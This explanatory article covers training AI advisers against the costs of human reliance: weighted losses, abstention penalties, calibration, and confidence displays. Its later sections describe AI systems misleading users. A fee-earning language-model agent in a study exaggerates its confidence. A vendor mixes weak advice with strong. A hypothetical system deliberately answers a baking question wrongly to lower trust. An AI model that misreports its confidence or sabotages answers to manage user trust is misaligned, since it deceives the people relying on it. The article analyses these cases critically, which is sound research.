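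The participants can also be unrepresentative. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people and seven used a simulated AI system. Losses from such studies are reasonable for comparing two interfaces, but they are weak evidence of how much a hospital would lose. The trivia players were at least experts at their own game, and the Wisconsin judge was making real decisions. A clinic that randomised advice among its own patients would also have real stakes. But its clinicians would have their own incentives, such as fear of blame for overruling the system, so the measured loss would reflect that clinic's working conditions as well as the system's advice.

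## Training a system against the loss

One way to reduce the measured loss from people's reliance is to build the stakes of each error into the system, which a developer can do in three ways. The developer can weight the errors during training, so that a missed illness counts four times as much as a needless referral. The developer can also train the model to give accurate probabilities, then use the stakes to convert them into advice. Or the system can show the probability and leave the clinician to apply the 80% threshold.

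If the model learned the same things under all three approaches, and users behaved as the cost table assumes, the three would lead to the same choices. Weighted training would lower the stated probabilities, as a direction-weighted loss does, so the threshold for them would be 50% instead of 80%. But weights change what a model learns, and clinicians don't always apply a threshold sensibly.

The weighting for stakes should also be applied only once. Suppose the developer trains with a 4 to 1 weight, the hospital's software team doesn't know this and divides the odds by 4 again, and clinicians still require 80% confidence. Each has applied the right ratio, but together they are far too cautious, because the true odds must reach 64 to 1, a reliability of 98.5%, before anyone accepts the advice.

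### Training for the team

Bansal and colleagues made an early attempt to train a system on the user's gains, using their table with a penalty of β for a wrong decision and a penalty of λ for the effort of working alone. A user who doubts the advice solves the task alone, so the system's mistakes in those cases do no harm. A model that can't be right everywhere could therefore trade accuracy on cases where users would ignore it for accuracy on cases where they would follow it.

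The researchers used a simulated user who accepted advice whenever the model's confidence reached the effort-adjusted threshold. In the main experiment this threshold was 75%, based on a user who is always right when working alone, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on two synthetic datasets and four real ones about loans, re-arrest and hospital deaths. They compared each with the same kind of classifier trained on the usual logarithmic score.

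The researchers' first attempts failed because the loss never changed. Training adjusts a model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. When the model's confidence is below 75%, the user ignores its advice, so a slightly different probability has no effect on the loss and there is no direction to follow. A new model is unsure about almost everything, so training stalled at the start. The researchers got around this by starting from a model they had already trained for accuracy. Any developer who trains directly on a cost table with one threshold will have the same problem, because the loss changes only when a probability crosses that threshold.

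The table shows three results for the linear classifier. Expected gain measures each piece of accepted advice by the probability the model assigned to the true answer, while realised gain counts only whether the final decision was right.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected gain | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.606 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
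| Re-arrest | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

(The paper's text gives 0.606 for the synthetic data, but the changes listed in its results imply 0.626.)

The method worked as intended on the synthetic data, where the team did better with a much less accurate classifier. On the credit data, the classifier learned to be uncertain about every case, so it never gave usable advice. Training still raised the expected gain, because a user who solves everything alone gains exactly 0.5. Expected gain rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, but realised gain fell in 9.

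Bansal and colleagues at first suspected that training had got stuck at a poor solution. They reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier, but the mismatch remained. They conclude that the two measures differ in a way that better optimisation can't fix.

The formula for the expected gain probably explains much of this. Suppose the advice is 90% reliable. If the model's confidence is 90%, its average score is 2 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) − 1, or 0.64. If its confidence is 100%, its average score is 2 × 0.9 − 1, or 0.80. The user accepts the advice and gains an average of 0.80 in both cases, so the score rises by 0.16 although only the model's confidence has changed. Bansal and colleagues say that this measure encourages calibrated probabilities, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Consistent with this explanation, the retrained classifiers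 made more high-confidence predictions.

The method also helped least when mistakes were most serious. On the hospital data, it improved expected gain by 0.066 when β was 1, by 0.008 when β was 3, and not at all when β was 5. A higher penalty raises the threshold for accepting advice, so the user would accept less of it and training has less to improve.

### Why weighted training can teach a model less

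A more common approach is to keep an ordinary loss and multiply it by a weight for the more serious error. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays, weighting errors on pneumonia cases 99 to 1. They trained one set of neural networks with the weight and another without it, then multiplied the second set's predicted odds of pneumonia by 99. They scored both sets on the weighted loss and repeated the comparison for other conditions and for photographs of everyday objects.

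| Class with the 99 to 1 weight | Loss with weighted training | Loss with adjustment afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cats, among 10 categories | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees, among 100 categories | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

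Adjusting models after training beat training them with weights in every comparison. The figures are averages of five runs, and for every class except infiltration, the worst adjusted run beat the best weighted one. Accounting for the costs at some stage was still necessary, because models trained without weights and never adjusted did much worse than the weighted ones.

Autor and colleagues' explanation is that, during training, a model has to learn how likely pneumonia is for each X-ray and choose what probability to output given what it has learned. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning.

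The output that minimises the weighted loss follows the same formula as the direction-weighted belief described earlier. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best output is 96% when the true probability of pneumonia is 20%, 99% when it is 50% and 99.7% when it is 80%. These outputs are almost the same, so learning to tell the three kinds of patient apart reduces the loss only slightly. If all the weight were on pneumonia, the best output would be 100% for every patient, and the model would have nothing to learn.

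The effect depends on the ratio. Suppose half the patients in a group have the illness, and the model could learn a feature that splits the group into two equal halves, with illness probabilities of 20% and 80%. The table shows how much learning this feature would reduce a weighted logarithmic loss. The weights add up to 1 in each row, so only the percentages can be compared between rows.

| Weights | Loss before | Loss after | Reduction |
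|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.347 | 0.250 | 28% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.187 | 25% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 15% |

At the referral's ratio, the incentive to learn is almost as strong as it is without weights, so weighted training probably does little harm. At 99 to 1, the incentive is about half as strong. Multiplying all the weights by a constant wouldn't help, because engineers would compensate by shrinking each training step.

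This result may not hold generally. The experiments cover two kinds of image task and one extreme ratio. The final classifications also improved less than the loss did. The score for correct decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for enlarged hearts or infiltration. Earlier studies of two-category problems found little difference between applying the costs during training and applying them afterwards. Autor and colleagues also note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Weighted training might therefore help when a model quickly learns the easy part of a task and the remaining difficulty is telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

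The finding is also compatible with the better results from Bansal and colleagues. An adjustment after training can change how the system acts on a probability, but it can't make a simple model more accurate on the cases that matter. When a model is too limited to fit all the data, training determines which cases it gets wrong, so the error costs are relevant during training.

### Penalising wrong answers from language models

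A language model usually answers in words, without giving a probability that someone can adjust later. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing never earns less than saying "I don't know".

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, credit a 2025 paper by Kalai and others with the argument that explicit penalties for errors would remove this incentive to guess. Their own version gives the model a confidence target t with each question. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

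p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

so the model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right. At t = 0.8, a right answer earns 0.2 and a wrong one loses 0.8, which is the referral's ratio of 4 to 1. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use the same incentive on another scale. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), which is again 80% when λ is 4. The rule itself dates from 1970, when Chow described it for pattern recognition.

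The cheapest option would be to state the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on 11 leading models with school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, using penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. With a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 per question, while one that never answers gets 0. (Telling models to refuse when unsure worked better in UtilityBench, where half the questions had no answer.)

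Training on the penalty had a much larger effect. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty λ. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. They repeated the training with another small model on harder mathematics problems. The last column below applies the referral's ratio to the published rates, so each wrong answer loses 4.

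| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with no penalty | 89% | 11.4% | Almost none | 0.43 |
| Trained with λ = 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% | 0.63 |
| Trained with λ = 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 0.52 |
| All five models in turn, most cautious first | 90% | 10.0% | Almost none | 0.50 |
| The same without the model that had no penalty | 89% | 6.9% | 5% | 0.61 |

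Too high a penalty makes a model decline questions it would have answered correctly, while too low a penalty lets through wrong answers. The last two rows show cascading, in which the most cautious model tries each question first and any question a model declines goes to a bolder one. Cascading answers more questions, but the boldest model never declines, even on questions that every other model has declined. At 4 to 1, the full cascade does worse than the single model with a penalty of 1.

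Maintaining a separate model for each cost ratio would be inconvenient, so the researchers also trained one model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. The share of questions it declined rose by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

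### Training for accuracy and choosing answers afterwards

Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training counts each response's reward only relative to the others for the same question, as Terven and colleagues point out. If every sampled response is an answer, raising the confidence target lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison doesn't change and the model gets no direct signal about the higher penalty. If every response is "I don't know", every reward is 0 and there is nothing to compare. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) attributes this type of collapse to the training process itself, which can lose both the signal from the rewards and the pull that keeps the model close to its original version.

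*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a model to abstain is worthwhile. Comparing methods is difficult because each answers a different share of the questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower error rate than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But with 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the first averages 0.05 points per question and the second 0.40. The paper therefore compares error rates only between methods that answer the same share.

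They compared TruthRL, a method that trains with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, with the original model plus a separate filter that withholds doubtful answers. A strong filter was as good as TruthRL at picking what to withhold. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 85% for the filter. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that its training had also made it better at answering, so they trained a model only to answer correctly and then added a filter.

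This simple combination had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than those of two other methods. The margin over TruthRL came entirely from the one reasoning model tested, and the combination was slightly worse on the other two models. Its clearer advantage is that it is easier to adjust. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining changed the share of questions it answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. A clinic that revised its ratio from 4:1 to 9:1 could adjust the filter immediately by changing its threshold. The evidence comes from fairly small models answering factual questions, so it may not carry over to medical advice.

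Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model about twice as large. They tested confidence targets of 65% and 85%, which correspond to ratios of about 1.9 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. In one approach, they trained the model itself on the score, and in the other, they trained a separate copy as a selector to judge whether each of the original model's answers was right. Scores are averages over the two targets.

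| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Score | Score on a second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, target stated in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Model trained on the score | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's own confidence | 71% | 36% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Original model's confidence, calibrated | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
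| Never answer | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On the first dataset, the filter was harmful without calibration and useful with it, although calibration did not change the ranking of the answers. On the second dataset, every method did worse than never answering. The researchers had calibrated the confidence scores on the first dataset and did not recalibrate them for the second, so the scores overstated how often the answers would be right. A clinic that buys a system calibrated at another hospital should expect the same problem.

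Training the model on the score gave inconsistent results across three repetitions. When the target in the prompt rose from 65% to 85%, the model answered only 2.0 points less often, and a version trained with a fixed penalty changed just as much. The researchers do not rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning, and the results from Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that it is possible, at least with a separate model for each penalty.

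Errors in grading also matter more when training depends on them. When Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses by hand, with help from a chatbot, they judged that their automatic grader had marked 40 correct answers wrong. They chose the sample for variety, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate. But a selector trained on such labels will withhold good answers, as it would if the cost ratio were higher.

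### Probabilities that move with the stakes

Adjusting afterwards assumes that a model's probability depends only on the evidence. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), using six small models and 200 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, they first asked only how likely a student was to drop out. They then gave the same facts with the costs of a needless intervention and a missed dropout, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

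When the models answered directly, mentioning the costs in the prompt changed their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability given in the same response. If a referral system's probability fell from 85% to 65% because the prompt mentioned missed illnesses, a clinician using the 80% threshold would reject advice worth accepting.

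Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the decision that minimised the expected cost. The shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. Contradictory decisions became rarer for every model, including in fields absent from the training, but they still made up 16–43% of the total when the prompt described the costs in a kind of wording that was new to the model. (Models that worked through the calculation in writing did better.)

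The researchers also removed one or both costs from some cases. The models giving direct answers identified what was missing 11–43% of the time before training and 85–99.7% afterwards. An adviser with this ability can ask for a missing cost instead of assuming one.

This training makes a model consistent but not necessarily accurate, because the target is the model's own earlier belief. A model that wrongly puts the risk at 5% will learn to make decisions that suit a 5% risk. Larger models may need the training less, since work cited by the researchers found that leading models are fairly coherent. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by asking for the probability in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the stakes.

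### The model's errors and the user's errors

All the penalties on language models described so far apply to what the model says, but the loss from reliance depends on what the user does with it, so the penalty and the loss can differ.

| What happens | Model's reward (λ = 4) | Loss from the user's reliance (4 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, user accepts it | −4 | 4 |
| Wrong answer, user rejects it | −4 | 0 |
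| Right answer, user accepts it | +1 | 0 |
| Right answer, user rejects it | +1 | 1 |

A reward based only on the model's errors doesn't measure under-reliance or the effect of wording. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 15 of them wrong, and users accept everything, for a loss of 60 units. A second version gives identical advice but sounds unsure about 20 pieces, 12 of which are wrong, and users reject those 20. They now accept three wrong pieces, which adds 12 units of loss, and reject eight correct ones, which adds 8, for a total of 20. Both versions get the same reward, although the second causes a third of the loss.

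To train on the difference, a developer needs a stand-in for the user. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses a simulated reader. The model writes a long answer to an open-ended request, and the reader, also a language model, uses that answer to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithmic score of the reader's probabilities. To reduce the computation, the researchers train smaller models to approximate the reader. These models first extract the possible answers from the text, then estimate the reader's probability for each.

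Because this score is proper, the model does best when its wording leaves the reader with an accurate belief. Suppose a claim is 70% likely to be right. If confident wording leads the reader to believe it at 95%, the average score is −0.93. If "probably" leads the reader to 70%, the average is −0.61, the highest possible. The method has no cost ratio, so readers with different stakes can each apply their own threshold to their resulting belief. A developer more worried about over-trust could replace the logarithmic score with a beta-weighted one that emphasises high thresholds, and accurate wording would still score best.

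The weak point in this training is the simulated reader. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) studied models that learn to communicate with a simulated listener. Speakers learned to exploit an overconfident listener and developed odd conventions that didn't work with other listeners. Training with a group of listeners produced better-calibrated listeners and speakers that could communicate with new listeners. A referral system trained on a single simulated doctor could learn phrases that move that doctor's belief to the right number but mean nothing to a real doctor.

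### Where to put the costs

These results suggest an order in which a developer could try the options, starting with the one that is easiest to reverse.

1. **Train for accuracy and calibrate.** This is the starting point in almost every case. The developer should check the calibration on the cases where people will use the system, and again whenever those cases change.
2. **Leave the costs to users if they know their stakes and can act on a probability.** The system should state the probability without reference to the costs. The developer then measures what users do, since many people will not apply a threshold correctly.
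3. **Otherwise, apply the threshold to the system's output.** This suits a clinic with an agreed ratio, or a system that has to choose between answering and declining. The ratio stays visible, and the clinic can change it without retraining.
4. **Put the costs into training only if the adjustment leaves a loss that training could remove.** A model too simple to be accurate everywhere is one such case, and a language model with no usable measure of confidence is another. The developer should start from the model trained for accuracy, and keep the new one only if it has a lower loss on held-out cases than adjusting afterwards.
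5. **Train on users' reactions if the wording is the problem.** The sign of this is a system with accurate probabilities whose users still accept the wrong advice. The reward should be a proper score of the reader's belief, with several different simulated readers, and the final test should involve real people.

For the referral, this means that the model should be calibrated and state a probability, and that either the system or the clinician should apply an 80% threshold, but not both. When a missed illness is 4 times as bad as a needless referral, the clinic has little reason to do more than this unless clinicians misread the probabilities. If a missed illness were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 99%, and the clinic would first have to find out whether the model can distinguish 98% from 99.5%.

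## When a lower loss rewards misleading the user

A developer who trains on users' reactions, or adjusts a display until the measured loss falls, changes what users believe, and sometimes a false belief produces the lowest loss. Direction-weighted losses have this fault built into their formula. The plain cost table is based only on what happens to the patient, but it can still reward a false statement if the user's reasoning, the weights or the system's incentives are flawed.

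### Where misleading gains nothing

Suppose half of the system's advice against a referral is 95% reliable and the other half is 45% reliable. A clinician who sees the correct reliability for each patient accepts the first half and rejects the second, for an expected loss of 32.5 units per 100 patients. If the system shows only the average, 70%, the clinician rejects all of it, for an expected loss of 70 units.

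Extra information can't hurt this clinician, who could always ignore it and choose as before. The statistician David Blackwell showed more generally in the early 1950s that, whatever the loss function, a person who reasons correctly does at least as well with a source of information as with any blurred copy of it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, prove a version for AI advice. In their model, a designer decides how to disclose a system's score to someone who also has private information. If both have the same payoffs and the person updates beliefs correctly, full disclosure is the best policy.

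False figures are no better, because a clinician who knows how the system alters them can at best convert them back, and one who doesn't will act on the wrong number.

The argument assumes that the clinician applies the right threshold, that the loss uses the clinician's own weights, that the system gains nothing from being followed, and that one decision doesn't affect the next.

### A faulty decision rule

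Suppose a clinician accepts advice only when the stated probability is above 95%, although the right threshold at a 4-to-1 cost ratio is 80%. For one patient, the advice is 88% reliable. If the system shows 88%, the clinician refers the patient, at an expected cost of 0.88. If it shows 96%, the clinician accepts the advice, at an expected cost of 0.12 × 4 = 0.48. The false figure lowers the expected cost by 0.40, so training the display on the cost table would push it towards showing more than 95% for all advice more than 80% reliable.

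A clinician who accepts advice too easily creates the opposite incentive, which is to understate the advice's reliability. If they accept any advice shown as more than 60% reliable, showing 55% for advice that is 75% reliable leads them to reject it and cuts the expected loss from 1.00 to 0.75.

Another clinician might apply the right threshold but discount any figure from a machine, believing 75% when shown 88%. Showing them 96% might raise their belief to the true 88%, so that a false figure produces an accurate belief. A proper score of the user's belief rewards this exaggeration, but penalises it for the clinician who takes figures at face value and sets the threshold too high.

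Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of exaggerating the confidence of advice given to people. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions by moving a pointer along a scale, which recorded both their answer and how sure they were. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, used in place of a model's output, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before any exaggeration.

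| Task | People alone | People after the advice | The advice itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Recognising cities in photographs | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm in online comments | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Guessing incomes from census data | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The advice helped, but people would have done better still by copying it, especially on the first two tasks.

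The researchers used these answers, from 246 people, to model how people respond to advice. One small neural network predicted whether a person would move the pointer, which happened about half the time, and another predicted how far. The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that gave the simulated people the best final answers. The change could make displayed confidence rise more steeply with real confidence and could set a minimum, but it never altered which answer the advice favoured. The search settled on a high minimum, so even low-confidence advice appeared fairly confident.

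In a new experiment with 50 people per task, those who saw the exaggerated confidence were more accurate on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did only the first two tasks, the gains were 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can mislead users in their experiments, and they say the method is not ready for practical use. The advice was usually better than the participants' own answers, none of the tasks needed an expert, and nobody used the system for long enough to adapt to it. The search also weighted all mistakes equally. Exaggerated confidence leads people to accept more advice, both right and wrong, and the combined gain for British participants was 5.2 correct answers per 100. If accepting wrong advice counts four times as much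 as accepting right advice, that gain would be worthwhile only if exaggeration caused fewer than about 1.7 extra acceptances of wrong advice per 100 answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a developer could run the search with a loss suited to serious mistakes.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that miscalibrated AI confidence made people do worse. Their 126 participants identified cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers varied only the average confidence the AI displayed.

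| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Accuracy gained from the advice | Participants who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

The two results are compatible. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their distortion to people who were underusing much better advice, which was 26 points more accurate than their own judgments on the paintings. Li and colleagues shifted the confidence up or down without first finding an error to correct. A developer would therefore need good evidence of how a particular group of users errs before expecting exaggeration to help them.

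### A loss with someone else's weights

Misleading the user can also lower the loss when the weights reflect someone else's interests. A vendor that earns a fee for each acceptance wants clinicians to accept more advice than is good for their patients. Suppose its system can distinguish advice that is 95% reliable from advice that is 45% reliable. If the system reports these figures accurately, clinicians accept 50 of every 100 pieces of advice.

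The vendor can raise this while showing only calibrated figures. It displays 80% for all 50 strong pieces and for 21 of the weak ones, and 45% for the rest. Advice marked 80% is right 80% of the time, so a clinician with an 80% threshold has no reason to refuse it. But the clinician now loses 70 units per 100 patients, the same as when ignoring the system.

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In the standard model, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits in advance to a rule for revealing information, and a fully rational receiver knows the rule. The sender gains by mixing bad cases with good ones until the receiver is only just willing to act.

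Feng and Tang work out how a designer would use a small permitted calibration error on top of this. Suppose the user has two possible actions and the designer always prefers one of them. The designer's best plan is to spend the whole allowance at the user's threshold. It marks the most reliable advice at exactly the threshold, adds progressively weaker advice until the allowance runs out, and leaves the remaining figures accurate. For the vendor's system, with the calibration error averaged over all patients, this gives:

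| What the vendor shows | Advice accepted per 100 patients | Clinician's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate figure for each patient | 50 | 32.5 |
| Mixed cases, no calibration error | 71 | 70 |
| Mixed cases, 1 point of error allowed | 74 | 75 |
| Mixed cases, 5 points allowed | 86 | 95 |
| Mixed cases, 10 points allowed | 100 | 120 |
| No system | – | 70 |

Each point of permitted calibration error adds 5 units to the loss, but mixing the cases adds 37.5 units even when there is no calibration error. A clinic that limits only the calibration error would miss most of the harm.

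For a wider class of designers, whose payoff depends only on what the user does, Feng and Tang find that the best display for the designer overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in between. They suggest that this might explain why neural networks are often badly calibrated at the extremes. That seems a stretch, because the ordinary training loss depends on whether the prediction was right, and this result assumes a payoff that does not. They also give an example in which the user does better as the allowed calibration error grows, up to a point, so a stricter limit isn't always safer.

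A false belief can also offset a disagreement about aims. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks when an organisation would prefer to hire someone who misjudges evidence. Suppose a chief executive thinks a worker deserves a bonus of 6 after a good report and 4 after a bad one, but the manager who sets the bonus prefers to move only half as far from the usual 5. A manager who reads the reports correctly pays 5.5 or 4.5. One who overestimates how much the reports reveal, and so thinks they justify 7 or 3, pays 6 or 4, as the executive wants.

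If the manager prefers to pay one unit more than the executive in every case, overconfidence doesn't help, because it spreads the same average overpayment unevenly. Espitia proves that a well-calibrated manager is best if and only if the manager's private information doesn't change the expected disagreement with the executive. When the two share the same aims, distorted beliefs only do harm. Espitia is writing about hiring, so nobody deceives the manager. But a clinic that thought its doctors responded too weakly to warnings could get the same effect by having its system exaggerate the warnings.

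### A system that earns its keep from reliance

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user relies on it. For each task in a series, the user can do it herself and be sure of success, or pay the agent to try it, which costs her less but may fail. If success is worth 5 units and delegating saves her 1, she should delegate when the agent is more than 80% likely to succeed, as in the referral.

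The agent learns whether its chance of success on each task is high or low, and then reports it as high or low. Honest agents report the truth, and strategic agents report whatever earns them the most fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how capable it is. She has to delegate a task to find out whether the agent would succeed at it.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents can't last in this game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could falsely claim high confidence without penalty. An agent whose reputation is good enough to keep the user's trust after a failure always claims high confidence. One with a more fragile reputation does so only some of the time, unless it cares mostly about the immediate fee. An agent might also understate its confidence, because the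 user never sees it fail on a task she does herself. In the model, strategic agents do this only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

The researchers then put a language model in the strategic agent's role, told it the true probability of success, and varied the user's beliefs and the importance of future fees across 100 situations. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, partly because it predicted that the user would accept a confident report about 68% of the time, when she was certain to accept it.

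The model also had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The game made its confidence less accurate and less informative.

| | Asked directly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between average confidence and accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

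Arghal and colleagues calculate that a naive user, who takes such an agent's reports at face value, would lose 68% of the benefit of an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated would still suffer 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. If every agent were strategic and fewer than 64% were highly capable, the naive user would be better off with no agent.

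The same reporting rates would more than double the clinic's loss. If the system called 98% of its strong advice and 56% of its weak advice reliable, only 77% of the advice labeled reliable would be correct. A clinician who knew this would reject all of it and lose 70 units per 100 patients, compared with 32.5 under accurate reporting. A clinician who trusted the label would lose 82.

These results come from one language model and a simulated user who follows a formula, and the experiment gave the model a financial motive. Deployed systems may not have one, but training could also give them a motive to mislead, since Arghal and colleagues cite studies in which tuning on human feedback produced manipulative and flattering behaviour. In the game, a contract that paid the agent 1 unit per delegated task and charged it 5 for each failure would help, because claiming high confidence would be profitable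 only when its chance of success was above 80%.

### Trust that carries over to the next task

So far, each false statement has changed the decision it accompanied. But people use one AI system for many tasks, and what they learn from one affects how much they trust the system with another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 participants and a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about questions on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

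Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they adjusted their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Their beliefs were the main influence on whether they let the AI answer.

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user starts afresh with each task. This is too strict for a real system, because a user who doesn't know how the system's abilities are related can reasonably take good grammar as weak evidence of good planning. Whether or not it is reasonable, carrying trust over between tasks gives a system that minimises total loss a reason to manage the user's trust.

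Suppose a user has had good results with baking questions and now believes the system is 99% likely to be right about drug doses. The true figure is 90%. As in the earlier dose example, accepting a wrong dose costs 50 units and rejecting a right one costs 1, so the threshold is about 98%, and each dose the user accepts has a regret of 4.1 units (0.10 × 50 − 0.90 × 1). The user's belief about baking is 95% and rests on the equivalent of nine earlier answers. One wrong baking time should lower that belief by 9.5 points. If the user adjusts half as far as they should, it falls by about 5 points, and at the carry-over rate in the experiment the belief about doses falls by about 1.7 points, to 97.3%. The user then looks up the dose. A spoiled cake costs 1 unit and each dose looked up saves 4.1, so the total loss is lower if the system gives a wrong baking time on purpose. (The carry-over rate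 describes an association across participants, so applying it to a single answer is only an illustration.)

Some planning methods for robots that work alongside people treat trust as a hidden quantity that the robot estimates and can raise or lower through its actions. The goal is usually good long-run results for the team, which does not rule out deliberately failing an easy task. A plain warning about doses is clearly better because it does not spoil any cakes. Deliberate failure has the lower loss only if users ignore the warning or the designers gave the system no way to issue one.

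### Whether a helpful distortion is worth its costs

The argument for distorting confidence is that it can lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare exaggerated confidence to a nudge that helps people take in a figure like 70%, because most people have poor intuitions about probability. The wording, colour or position of any display also influences belief to some extent, so a developer can't avoid influencing users. If clinicians tend to interpret 88% as 75%, wording that leaves them believing 88% is good communication, and the developer can explain it openly.

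Leaving a clinician convinced that advice is 96% reliable when it is 88% reliable is much harder to justify. The developer usually sees only that the clinician refuses anything below 95%, and so can't tell whether this threshold is too strict for a true ratio of 4 to 1 or correct for patients whose true ratio is 19 to 1. Suppose reliability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the system shows 96% for everything above 80%. Per 100 patients, this lowers the loss by 11.3 units if the clinician's threshold was a mistake and raises it by 45 if the threshold was correct. The developer would need to be at least 80% sure that the threshold was a mistake for the false figure not to raise the expected loss.

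A false belief can also affect more than the original decision. The clinician might quote the 96% to a patient who wants to weigh the risk themselves, or rely on it the next day for a much frailer patient.

Users may also find out that they are being misled. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in its predictions, which were as accurate as before. The average trust rating fell from 5.2 to 4.4 in the overconfident group. People accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly. A clinician who stopped listening to the AI would lose 0.95 units on each piece of 99% reliable advice, more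 than twice the loss avoided by showing the false figure on the 88% advice.

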